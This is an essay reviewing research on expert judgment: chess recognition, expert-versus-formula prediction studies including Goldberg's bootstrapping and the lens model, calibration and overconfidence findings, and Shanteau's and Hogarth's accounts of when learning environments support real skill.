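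Time pressure is a more direct test, since recognition is fast and looking ahead is slow. Players who are strong at normal speed are generally also strong at blitz, where each side has about five minutes for the whole game, so much of their skill doesn't depend on long thought. But rating differences predict results less well as the time limit gets shorter, so strong players seem to lose some of their advantage. Neither finding cleanly separates recognition from looking ahead, because strong players may also look ahead faster.

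In *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues chose two positions, one in which looking ahead helped find the best move and one in which it didn't. They searched two years of online games for positions that had come up thousands of times and used a chess program to compare the move that looks best at first glance with the move that is best after a deep search. In one position these moves were the same. In the other, a bishop move looked best, but a deep search favored a queen move that raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points.

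More time improved players' moves only in the second position. The weakest players gained the most. The strongest also improved, but they already played quite good moves in games with one minute per side. This suggests strong players recognize at a glance much of what weaker players have to work out. The evidence comes from just two positions, though. Players also choose their own time limits, so those who prefer slow games may differ in other ways from those who prefer fast ones.

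Klein's model also implies that the first option an expert thinks of should usually be a good one. *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (Klein, Wolf and colleagues, 1995) examined this in chess players. In a later experiment by Medvegy and colleagues, 34 players gave an instant move for each position, listed alternatives, and then picked the best. They came up with about three moves on average and often chose the first. Quality fell from the first move to the second to the third. Time pressure made weaker players' decisions worse but did not affect the quality of the grandmasters' moves.

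In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (2026), Raab, Klenk and colleagues repeated the experiment with 92 players who were weaker on average. The players' first moves were not clearly better than the ones they thought of later. Their instant choices were no worse than their considered ones, but they were especially vulnerable under time pressure in tactical positions, where a player must find a concrete threat or opportunity right away. Players seem to need a high level of skill before their first ideas deserve special trust, but the study used too few positions, only four, to show how high that level is.

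### Why chess is a best case

These experiments support Simon's view of intuition as recognition better than any interview could. Chase and Simon removed the familiar patterns but kept the same pieces, board and players, and the master's advantage nearly disappeared. The evidence is less direct for choosing moves than for remembering positions. Masters choose well even with little time, as we would expect if recognition supplies their moves, but nobody has shown that they play worse when the familiar patterns are removed.

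Chess is also about as favorable to intuition as an activity can be. The rules are fixed, all the pieces are visible, and a combination that won by force a century ago still wins today. A serious player can play thousands of games, learn the result of each immediately, and go over the mistakes with a stronger player or a computer. Even so, Kahneman and Klein write that strong players need a decade of serious play to build their store of patterns. Masters can also fixate on familiar solutions, and they play worse outside the openings they specialize in.

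We can't infer from success under these conditions how many other professions offer similar ones. Nor can we infer it from the memory experiments in other fields, because people can learn to remember recurring patterns that predict nothing. A stock trader might remember price charts as well as a chess master remembers positions and still be unable to predict which shares will rise.

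## Studies that compare experts with formulas

Few professions can score each judgment the way a chess program scores each move, but many have records of how cases turned out, such as who broke parole or which students failed. Researchers can give an expert and a statistical rule the same cases and score both against these outcomes. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl distinguish the two methods by how they combine information. In the clinical method, a person weighs the information informally, sometimes after discussing the case with colleagues. The mechanical method uses a fixed procedure, such as an equation. The equation can include an interviewer's impression if the interviewer records it as a rating.

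The sociologist Ernest Burgess made one of the earliest comparisons in 1928, as Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes. Burgess listed 21 facts about prisoners in Illinois, such as age, type of offense and whether the man had ever held a job. Each man got one point for every favorable fact. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points did. Burgess also compared his method, with a cutoff of ten points, with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists:

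| Predictor | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain" for difficult cases, whereas the points gave a prediction for every man.

Meehl's 1954 book reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with formulas, most of them involving clinical psychologists, and the formulas did better in nearly all of them. According to Kahneman and Klein, the formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had. The clinicians' additional information therefore did not make up for weaknesses in how they combined it.

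Later reviews found a less one-sided pattern, with many ties. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behavior. Formulas did substantially better in just under half of the studies, experts did in 8, and the rest showed no clear difference. Depending on the analysis, the share that clearly favored formulas ranged from 33 to 47 percent. On average, formulas were about 10 percent more accurate. A second review, which Recht also cites, covered 48 comparisons and found that 52 percent favored the formula, 38 percent were about even and 10 percent favored the clinician. When the two are about even, the formula is often the better choice because it costs less than an expert's time.

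### A model of each clinician

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, asked whether a formula could help even where nobody had recorded outcomes from which to build it. One of his examples was a psychologist at a suicide prevention center, who only occasionally learns what happened to a caller. He proposed building the formula from the psychologist's own judgments.

Goldberg needed cases with known answers to test this idea, and Meehl had already collected some. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic. They worked from each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. The patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, which had diagnosed each as psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He did not use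 the diagnoses in this step.

Twenty-five of the 29 models (86 percent) matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists they were modeled on, even though the task should have suited the psychologists. Meehl had chosen it because clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on complex patterns among the scores, which a simple weighted sum would miss. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the other nine-tenths, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72 percent of the comparisons.

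The margins were small. A correlation of 0 would mean that the ratings had no linear relationship to the diagnoses, and 1 would mean a perfect match:

| Predictor | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Formula that adds three scales and subtracts two | 0.44 |

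Kahneman and Klein call Goldberg's result the most dramatic illustration of how inconsistency harms judgment. The typical gain was only 0.03, which is not dramatic, but it is surprising that an imitation of a psychologist's method beat the psychologist at all.

Goldberg's explanation is that people don't apply their own method the same way every time. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently than they did the week before. These random variations are unrelated to the patient's condition, so over many cases they can only reduce accuracy. Fitting a model to hundreds of ratings removes most of the variation and keeps the method.

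Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists has a similar effect, because their random errors partly cancel. If inconsistency is the problem, a model of the average should add little, and Goldberg found that it added nothing (0.33 for the model, 0.35 for the average itself). Averaging worked better than modeling one typical psychologist, but it requires every psychologist to judge every case.

### The lens model

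The lens model separates inconsistency from the other limits on accuracy. It is based on the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who held that people can't observe an outcome directly and have to infer it from cues. Researchers gave the model its mathematical form in 1964. They fit one weighted sum of the cues to the outcomes and another weighted sum of the same cues to the person's judgments. The two sums are related as follows:

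r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r | Accuracy: the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes |
| Re | Predictability of the environment: how closely the best weighted sum of the cues matches the outcomes |
| Rs | Consistency: how closely a weighted sum of the cues matches the person's own judgments |
| G | Matching: the correlation between the predictions of the two weighted sums, which is high if the person weights the cues correctly |
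| C | Knowledge outside the sums: the correlation between the parts of the outcomes and of the judgments that the two sums fail to explain |

Suppose a judge weights the cues perfectly (G = 1) and knows nothing beyond them (C = 0), so the second half of the equation is zero. In a noisy environment where Re is 0.5, a judge with a consistency of 0.7 has an accuracy of 1 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. A rule that applies the same weights with perfect consistency reaches 0.5, and no weighted sum of these cues can do better. If Re were 0.9, the same inconsistent judge would reach 0.63. A noisy environment therefore limits the accuracy of both judges and rules, and a mediocre judge in a predictable field can be more accurate than a perfect rule in an unpredictable one.

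An expert can exceed this limit only through C, by using a cue that the formula lacks or by noticing a pattern that a weighted sum can't express. In the noisy example, a C of 0.3 would add about 0.19 to the judge's accuracy, bringing it to 0.54, slightly better than the rule. The judge would match the rule at a C of about 0.24.

Goldberg's psychologists averaged only 0.08 for knowledge outside the formula. With their other averages (G = 0.68, Re = 0.46, Rs = 0.77), perfect consistency would have given an accuracy of about 0.31. Inconsistency lowered their accuracy by about 0.07, and their outside knowledge raised it by less than 0.05. So their departures from the formula contained some insight, but too little to make up for the noise. "Consistency" is a slightly misleading name for Rs, because a judge who reliably uses a cue missing from the model will also score below 1.

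### Five decades of lens studies

The working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined lens model results for 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and models of the same judges averaged 0.64. The published article (2008) uses a slightly different set of 249 tasks. These averages don't measure how accurate professionals are, because most of the tasks were laboratory exercises with only two or three cues.

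People used the cues about equally well in noisy and predictable environments. Their matching and consistency were almost uncorrelated with predictability, although their accuracy did depend on it. So a person who does poorly in a noisy field may be using the available cues as skillfully as someone who does well in a predictable one.

The findings on feedback complicate Kahneman and Klein's second condition. Karelaia and Hogarth found that people did better when they could practice a task, but they found no evidence that learning the outcome of each judgment helped. Telling people how the cues related to the outcome did help. One likely reason is that people learn little from a single outcome in a noisy task such as poker. The practice was also short, averaging about 100 trials, whereas nurses and commanders practice for years. Still, the result suggests that quick feedback may not be enough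 when people have to work out from outcomes alone which cues matter.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covered only tasks that resembled real decisions and excluded studies that gave people feedback. Models of judges were more accurate than the judges themselves in 42 of 52 tasks, with an average gain in correlation of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices but 0.03 for experts, and the uncertainty interval for experts included zero. There was no gain for a small group of forecasters predicting temperature and rain. Replacing an expert with a model of that expert may therefore improve accuracy very little.

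However, this is a weaker test than Meehl's, because a model of a judge copies the judge's mistaken weights, while a formula built from outcomes can correct them. In Goldberg's data, the simple formula had a correlation of 0.44 with the patients' actual diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical model of a psychologist.

### What a formula needs and what it leaves out

Kahneman and Klein write that naturalistic researchers have little faith in formal methods because they doubt that universal rules suit judgments in complex situations. This objection is strongest where nobody can build a good formula. Fitting a formula requires similar past cases, a measurable outcome and stable conditions. Recht points out that it also requires a small set of possible answers and machine-readable data. Parole decisions meet these requirements fairly well. The rescue of the woman on the overpass met almost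 none of them, since there was no file of similar rescues and the commander had to come up with the options himself. Meehl likewise thought that clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

Researchers could compare experts with formulas only on tasks where a formula was possible, so the 136 studies are not a fair sample of everything experts do. The results can't show that a formula would beat a fire commander, and they don't show that experts are good at the tasks the studies left out.

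A formula can work without some of these requirements. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, presents evidence that weighted sums beat clinical intuition at predicting numerical outcomes even when the weights are all equal or chosen by intuition. Simple rules have also beaten individual forecasters on questions about AI and other subjects. Building an equal-weight formula doesn't require past outcomes, only a list of relevant cues and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. But without outcomes, nobody can check whether the list is right. Goldberg's method has the same weakness, because if a psychologist's way of judging has no validity, a model will apply it with perfect consistency and still have no validity.

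Experts may also notice something that the formula omits. In Meehl's example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90 percent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the table. In a real case, some of the signs that the neonatal nurses used had not yet appeared in the medical literature, so a formula based on the textbooks of the time would have left them out.

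Karelaia and Hogarth's figures give this objection some support. In tasks with more than three cues, people's accuracy averaged 0.62 when they had to find or assess the cues themselves and 0.46 when the experimenter supplied the values. C was also higher when people had to find the cues, which suggests they used information the researchers had not recorded. Since most studies supply the values, they may miss part of what experts do well. The two groups of tasks differed in other ways too, so the gap doesn't measure this skill precisely.

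Meehl accepted that clinicians might spot "broken legs," unusual facts that justify overriding a formula, but he wanted a record of how often they were right when they thought they had. He asked why we should care that a clinician feels surer than usual about a case. That feeling deserves weight only if the clinician's past exceptions have turned out better than the formula's predictions. This demand is fair where exceptions are common enough to build a record, but it is harder to meet for a commander who overrides standard procedure a few times in a career. A sensible division of labor, which Goldberg also recommended, is for experts to look for new cues and a formula to combine them.

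Recht argues that Meehl's contest favors statistics almost by definition, because it scores judges on averages. Suppose 30 percent of people with identical records commit another crime. Predicting 30 percent for everyone gives the best possible Brier score, 0.21 (lower is better). A judge who has no other information and predicts 10 percent for half of them and 50 percent for the other half will score 0.25 on average. The reasoning is correct, but it assumes that the formula has the right percentage and that the judge knows nothing outside the record. Whether these assumptions hold in a given profession has to be tested, so the comparisons were still worth making.

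The right percentage can also change. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because the systems become less accurate, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades despite becoming ineffective within years. Language models can now process detailed health records, which expands the range of usable data, but more data doesn't stop a rule from going out of date. Recht also warns that relying on formulas can erode expertise. A clinician who has deferred to a score for years will have had less practice at the judgments needed to notice that it no longer works.

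## Studies of confidence and accuracy

Meehl wanted to know how often clinicians were right when they felt unusually sure. Researchers can test this by asking people how confident they are and then checking the outcomes. Kahneman's assessments of officer candidates were an early example and led him to name the illusion of validity.

*Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (Kahneman, 2011) describes one of the tests. Eight soldiers who had never met had to get themselves and a long log over a six-foot wall. If the log touched the ground or the wall, they had to start again. Kahneman and a colleague noted who took charge, who gave up and who berated a comrade for a mistake. After several such tests, they discussed each man and graded his leadership.

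Their impressions were usually clear, so they made definite predictions, such as that one man would never make it and another would be a star. Every few months they compared their grades with the opinions of the commanders at the training school, and found that their predictions were only slightly better than blind guesses. The news depressed them for a while, but within minutes of watching the next group at the wall, they again felt that they could see each man's true nature. Kahneman chose the word "illusion" because visual illusions still fool the eye after one knows the truth.

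Kahneman's story is better evidence about the assessors' confidence than about the tests' accuracy. He gives no figures. The comparison left out the candidates who looked weakest, because they never reached the school, so a test that could identify only hopeless candidates would have looked almost useless. The commanders' opinions may also have been unreliable. But the assessors accepted the statistics and still felt sure about the next candidate.

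### Why weak evidence can feel convincing

In 1973 Kahneman and Tversky gave an example of how coherent evidence makes people more confident in their predictions. People feel surer predicting the final grades of a student who earned only Bs in the first year than the grades of a student who earned a mix of As and Cs.

Agreement between pieces of evidence is a good reason for confidence when they are independent, but they often agree because they measure the same thing. Suppose two test scores each correlate at 0.4 with later performance. If the scores are unrelated to each other, the best combination correlates at 0.57 with performance. If they correlate at 0.8 with each other, the best combination reaches only 0.42, so the second test adds almost nothing. Yet the closely related scores will agree more often and seem more convincing. Kahneman's observations at the wall had this weakness,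 since they all came from a short time in one artificial situation.

More information can make people more overconfident. In a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp, which the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes, people read a case study in stages. As they read more, the gap between how accurate they thought they were and how accurate they were grew.

### How experience can sustain false confidence

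In 1978 Einhorn and Hogarth explained how experience can increase overconfidence. People use their judgments to choose actions, and those actions often determine which outcomes they see.

Suppose that 100 people apply for 50 places and that 60 of them would succeed if admitted. A judge with no skill, who might as well choose at random, can expect this result:

| Applicants | Would succeed | Would fail | Does the judge find out? |
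|---|---|---|---|
| 50 accepted | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| 50 rejected | 30 | 20 | No |

The judge sees that most of the accepted applicants succeed and may take this as a sign of skill, although the rejected applicants would have done equally well. If the accepted applicants also get extra help that turns ten of the failures into successes, the judge sees 40 of 50 succeed. A skilled judge whose 50 choices included 40 of the 60 good applicants, and who gave them no help, would see the same result. The two cases differ in how many of the rejected applicants would have succeeded, 30 in the first and 20 in the second, but neither judge learns this.

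Einhorn and Hogarth built these factors into a formal model and found that people could become and stay confident in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions. The model does not show how often this happens.

People could sometimes test their judgment, but only by risking a loss. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, imagine a busy waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well. He gives them better service, they tip well, and he concludes that he was right. To find out whether he can tell, he would have to serve some promising customers badly and some unpromising ones well, risking income to test a belief that already seems correct.

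In 1979, a new law forced a medical school in Houston to admit 50 more applicants, whom it had rejected largely because of their interviews. According to *Belief in the Unstructured Interview*, there were no meaningful differences between these students and the others in dropout rates, academic results or clinical results by the end of their training and a first postgraduate year. Fifty students are too few to rule out a small benefit from the interviews, but without the law the interviewers would not have seen how these applicants did, and would have had no reason to doubt their own judgment.

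Even complete feedback may not change people's minds. A firm that advised wealthy clients gave Kahneman the annual results of about 25 advisers over eight years. He ranked the advisers in each year and calculated the correlation between the rankings for all 28 pairs of years. The correlations averaged 0.01, so an adviser's rank in one year did not help predict their rank in another. The advisers may all have been equally skilled rather than unskilled, but either way the firm was paying bonuses for luck. The executives did not dispute the analysis, and it did not seem to bother them. One said of himself that he had done very well for the firm and that nobody could take that away from him.

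### Weather forecasters and physicians

The US National Weather Service has issued rain probabilities nationwide since 1965, according to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984). In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), Murphy and Winkler found that the forecasters were well calibrated.

Physicians did much worse in a 1981 study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead. Nine physicians estimated the probability of pneumonia for 1,531 patients with a cough. When they were most confident, they put the probability at about 88 percent, but fewer than 20 percent of those patients had pneumonia. If the true figure was 20 percent, the physicians' Brier score for these patients was about 0.62, while an estimate of 20 percent for each of them would have scored 0.16.

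Feedback is the most obvious explanation for the difference. A weather forecaster gives a probability of rain every day and soon learns whether it rained, whatever the forecast was. A physician seldom writes down a probability, may not order an X-ray for a patient who seems well, and may never learn what happened to the patient. A 1981 review of the research, excerpted in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), points out that weather forecasters also typically have years of practice putting numbers on their uncertainty.

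But the two professions differ in other ways. The weather service also produces probabilities by statistical methods, which may explain some of the forecasters' calibration. Physicians may give high estimates because missing a case of pneumonia is more dangerous than ordering an unnecessary X-ray.

Training experiments test the effect of practice more directly. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for Calibration*, found that three training sessions were enough to improve people's calibration. About a third of the participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before training. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others, so good calibration on one kind of question is weak evidence of good calibration on another.

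### Strength and weight of evidence

In 1992, Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed that people pay too much attention to the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, and too little to its weight, meaning how reliable it is. A glowing letter of recommendation from someone who hardly knows the candidate is strong evidence with little weight. The proposal implies that people will be overconfident about such evidence and underconfident about evidence that is plentiful but not extreme.

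Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, includes an earlier draft of their paper. In one experiment, 16 students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times out of five, without knowing which side it favors. They saw the results of various numbers of spins and estimated the probability that the coin favored heads. Each head multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the correct answer depends only on how many more heads than tails there are:

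| Heads | Tails | Correct probability | Students' median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 77% | 85% |
| 6 | 3 | 77% | 67% |
| 10 | 7 | 77% | 59.5% |
| 5 | 0 | 88% | 92.5% |
| 11 | 6 | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 | 14 | 88% | 60% |

The students were somewhat too sure after three heads in a row and not nearly sure enough after 33 spins. The proportion of heads affected their estimates about six times as much as the number of spins, although in that analysis the two should have counted equally.

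Griffin and Tversky found a similar neglect of base rates. Another group of students considered a coin that, before any spins, had only a 10 percent chance of favoring heads. After seven heads in ten spins, the correct probability that it favors heads is 36 percent, but the students' median estimate was 60 percent. The same neglect may partly explain the errors in the pneumonia estimates, because a patient's symptoms can point strongly to pneumonia even though most people with a cough don't have it.

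These experiments were small and used imaginary coins, and evidence in real life rarely divides so neatly into strength and weight. *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets* (Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2001) tested the idea in laboratory markets, where people traded with one another. Strength and weight affected the traders' confidence too, and the traders lacked the self-insight to stop trading when they were biased.

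The theory also predicts underconfidence when people know a great deal but lean only slightly one way. Tversky and Griffin asked 24 colleagues who were choosing between two job offers how likely they were to take each one. On average they gave the offer they preferred a 66 percent chance, and 23 of the 24 took it. Tversky and Griffin acknowledge that the colleagues may have been reluctant to sound committed. But students who predicted their own answers to an opinion poll were also slightly underconfident, with an average confidence of 81 percent and an accuracy of 87 percent.

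### Objections to the research on overconfidence

Much of the evidence for overconfidence comes from quizzes. According to *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, people in one series of experiments were 65 to 70 percent confident when they were right about half the time. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) cite studies in which people were wrong on about 20 percent of the answers they called absolutely certain, and were willing to bet money on them.

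Critics object that experimenters may have chosen unusually tricky questions. If a quiz asks whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, many people will be confident and wrong, even if they are usually right when they feel equally sure about other cities. Tversky and Griffin tried to avoid this problem by asking 111 students about twelve events in the following two weeks, such as whether a football team would win or tie its next two games. The students' average confidence was 77 percent and their accuracy was 62 percent. However, they all judged the same twelve events, so a few surprising results could have made the whole group look overconfident.

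Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that even ideal judges should not always expect to be well calibrated. Ideal judges who learn each outcome before making the next judgment should always expect good calibration. Without that feedback, they should expect it only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose an investor gives each of 20 companies a 70 percent chance of surviving the year but believes nearly all of them would fail in a recession. The investor should expect either far more than 14 survivors or far fewer, and a bad year would not prove that 70 percent was unreasonable. Kadane and Lichtenstein still suspect that the earlier findings of widespread overconfidence are sound.

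Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, criticize how researchers have interpreted the hard-easy effect, the finding that people are overconfident on hard quizzes and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones. Part of the effect is arithmetic, since someone whose average confidence is 75 percent on every quiz will be 15 points overconfident when 60 percent of the answers are right and 15 points underconfident when 90 percent are right. Someone who reports 100 percent confidence also can't be underconfident, because the scale goes no higher. Random error exaggerates the highest ratings too, since some answers get 100 percent only because the person happened to round up. Juslin and colleagues argue that belief in a general overconfidence bias has survived partly because researchers focused on some data and neglected the rest.

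These are good reasons to doubt that people are overconfident about everything, but they matter less to someone who has to act on a stated probability. Random error may explain part of the physicians' overestimates, but a patient who took the 88 percent literally would have been badly misled whatever the cause.

People's confidence can be informative even when they are overconfident. Answers that people call certain are right about 80 percent of the time, far more often than the 50 percent expected from guessing between two options. A listener who knows this can interpret "certain" as "about 80 percent likely."

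Some professionals also seem to know where their skill ends. Kahneman and Klein write that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically refuse to make judgments outside their field. They attribute this to standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. Some physicians are also good at noticing when a case fits no familiar pattern and needs a deliberate search for the diagnosis. But Kahneman and Klein don't think even experts are good at knowing which of their hunches about ordinary cases are wrong. Their examples come from experience with these professions, not from scored judgments.

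Feeling like an expert can even lead people to make worse bets. In another of Tversky's experiments, with Chip Heath, some participants considered themselves experts on football but not politics, and others the reverse. They predicted games and election results, then ranked bets on their own predictions against lotteries with the same stated chance of winning. They preferred to bet on the subject they felt they knew, but those bets won only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for their weaker subject and 70 percent for the lotteries. The participants were amateurs, so professionals with better feedback might do better.

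### What a listener can infer

An expert's confidence is informative only if the expert is confident more often when right than when wrong. Suppose an expert is right half the time and sounds certain in 60 percent of the correct judgments and 30 percent of the incorrect ones. Out of 200 judgments, the expert will sound certain in 90, and 60 of those, or 67 percent, will be correct. If a second expert is also right half the time but sounds certain in 60 percent of both correct and incorrect judgments, only 50 percent of the certain-sounding judgments will be correct. A listener who hears a single confident judgment can't tell which of the two experts made it.

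An expert's confidence alone is therefore little reason to change one's mind. It is also little reason to prefer the more confident of two experts, who may just have a more coherent story or speak more boldly. Differences in confidence between one expert's judgments are probably more useful, because the person's habits of speech stay the same. Kahneman advises believing experts who admit uncertainty and not taking high confidence at face value. This is sensible, though people can also express too little confidence, as the colleagues with two job offers did.

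Tversky and Griffin note that overconfidence shrinks or disappears when people estimate how many of their answers are right overall instead of how sure they are of each one. It may therefore help to ask an expert how many of their last ten similar judgments turned out well. But this works only if the expert has seen a fair sample of the outcomes. An unskilled judge whose accepted applicants received extra help might sincerely report eight successes, even if the help produced many of them.

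## Comparisons of professions and learning environments

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to skill, but the kind of work the expert does may be a better one. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) compared professions to explain why two groups of researchers had reached conflicting conclusions about experts. Shanteau argued that they disagreed because they had studied different professions. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied people who work on static problems, such as physicists.

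Kahneman and Klein summarize what the review found:

| Evidence on performance | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
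| Good at some tasks and poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Shanteau then looked for features of the work that separated the good performers from the poor ones. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, list them as ten pairs. The last column gives a plausible reason why each might matter, which is not the same as experimental evidence that it does:

| Favors good performance | Favors poor performance | How it could affect learning |
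|---|---|---|
| Static stimuli | Changing stimuli | A soil sample stays the same while a student learns to read it, but a market can change before the lesson is of any use |
| Decisions about things | Decisions about behavior | Grain doesn't react to an inspector, but people can change their plans or hide them |
| Experts agree on the stimuli | Experts disagree | Teachers who see the same thing can correct students consistently |
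| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems | Useful cues show up after fewer cases |
| Some errors expected | Few errors expected | People can study mistakes they are free to admit, but tend to hide shameful ones |
| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks | Similar cases can be compared |
| Feedback available | Feedback unavailable | Results expose cues that don't work |
| Objective analysis available | Subjective analysis only | A measurement can settle an argument |
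| Problem can be split into parts | Problem can't be split | A student can practice and check one part at a time |
| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare | Aids make judgments more consistent and draw attention to the right cues |

### How far the comparison can be trusted

How competent a profession looks depends on whom its members have to beat. Larrick and Feiler give the example of American football teams choosing college players. Players whom the teams choose early tend to have better careers, so the scouts have skill and would easily beat novices. But no team chooses reliably better than the others, because they have all invested heavily in scouting. Stockbrokers similarly try to beat a market price that other professionals have helped to set. Livestock judges don't have to outguess each other, so they and stockbrokers may differ less in skill than their places in the table suggest.

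Classifying whole professions also hides fractionated expertise like that of the nurses, physicians and auditors. *Expertise of Court Judges* (Shanteau and Dalgleish, 2010) argues for assessing experts on the specific tasks they perform, not on general characteristics that are supposed to apply in every field.

Shanteau found the ten characteristics after he knew which professions did well. Because he had only 21 professions to explain, other lists would probably fit too. Someone who already knows that psychiatrists predict badly may also be quicker to call the problems they work on unpredictable. A stronger test would have people rate tasks without knowing how the experts had performed, then check whether the ratings predicted the results. *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains* (Thomas and Lawrence, 2018) also uses task characteristics to explain why skill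 differs between fields, but explaining known differences is easier than predicting new ones.

The characteristics also tend to occur together. Physics has nearly all the favorable ones and clinical psychology nearly all the unfavorable ones, so comparing the two fields can't show which characteristics matter. Some may result from competence rather than cause it, since a field that understands its subject can build decision aids and break problems into parts. Agreement among practitioners is especially weak evidence of competence. Larrick and Feiler point out that an astrologer can reason consistently, even eloquently, without predicting anything, and astrologers who learned from the same book would presumably agree with one another.

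There are exceptions to individual rows too. Test pilots do well although an aircraft in flight changes constantly and people expect them to make few errors. Stockbrokers do badly although they make similar decisions every day and can look up the price at any time. Predictability and feedback are the most likely causes of the differences in performance, because most of the other characteristics probably work through them. For instance, static objects are easier to predict, and objective measurements provide better feedback.

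Waters and Gobet conclude in *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts* that some of the most trustworthy experts may work on questions of modest importance to society. They reason that the most regular fields, such as chess and physics, deal with systems that are largely closed to outside influences, while politics and economies are open to them.

### The physician who spread typhoid

Feedback can be fast, clear and plentiful and still teach the wrong lesson. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell a story by the medical author Lewis Thomas about a physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who was famous for recognizing typhoid fever in its early stages. He believed he could detect the disease by feeling patients' tongues, and his predictions were always right. But he didn't wash his hands between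 patients, so he was spreading the disease himself, and Thomas judged him a more effective carrier than Typhoid Mary, the cook who infected dozens of New Yorkers.

Robin Hogarth used this story in 2001 to introduce the idea of a wicked learning environment, in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it links each outcome to the relevant judgment or action. This definition of "wicked" covers both a physician who never hears what happened to a patient and one who gets misleading feedback. Waters and Gobet separate these cases, calling an environment unkind if its feedback is delayed or inconsistent and wicked only if the feedback is inaccurate.

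Hogarth and colleagues made the idea more precise in 2015. They compare the cases a person learns from with the cases the person will have to judge. The environment is kind if the two sets match, or if they differ only through random error. It is wicked if they differ systematically, which can happen in four ways. The numbers in these examples are invented:

| How the cases fail to match | Example | What experience suggests | The truth |
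|---|---|---|---|
| Some kinds of case are missing from experience | A cook who wants to open a restaurant looks at the 20 in town, of which 15 make money. Another 30 have closed. | 75% of restaurants succeed | 30% succeed (15 of 50) |
| Experience includes kinds of case that no longer occur | Half of a firm's recruits used to be top students, of whom 90% did well. Of the other half, 50% did well. Top students have stopped applying, but the manager doesn't know. | 70% of new recruits will do well | 50% will |
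| Something changes the outcomes the person sees | A physician feels the tongues of 20 patients. Two already have typhoid, and he infects the other 18. | The tongue test is right 20 times out of 20 | With clean hands, 2 of the 20 would have fallen ill |
| Experience has no bearing on the outcome | A manager hires ten good-looking people, and seven do well. Seven in ten plain-looking people would also have done well. | Good looks are a sign of ability | Looks make no difference |

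More experience doesn't correct a systematic mismatch. If the cook studied 200 surviving restaurants instead of 20, the 75 percent estimate would be more precise but still wrong. People can also create a mismatch themselves by giving up too early. Suppose a new procedure works 70 percent of the time and every manager tries it once. The 30 percent who see it fail may drop it and never find out that they were unlucky, while the others keep using it and learn how often it works.

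The scheme is useful for finding the source of an error but harder to use in advance. The cook has to know that the closed restaurants existed, and the manager has to know that the applicants have changed. The scheme's answer also depends on which cases count as similar. A restaurant owner could compare a new restaurant with all restaurants, with those on the same street, or with those run by experienced cooks, and each comparison might give a different answer.

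### Wrong lessons and nothing to learn

A learning environment can have low validity, meaning that the available cues predict the outcome poorly, without being wicked. Waters and Gobet give the example of a fair roulette wheel. They call this environment kind because a gambler sees the result of every spin within seconds and past spins are a representative sample of future ones. But no cue predicts where the ball will land, so there is no skill to acquire.

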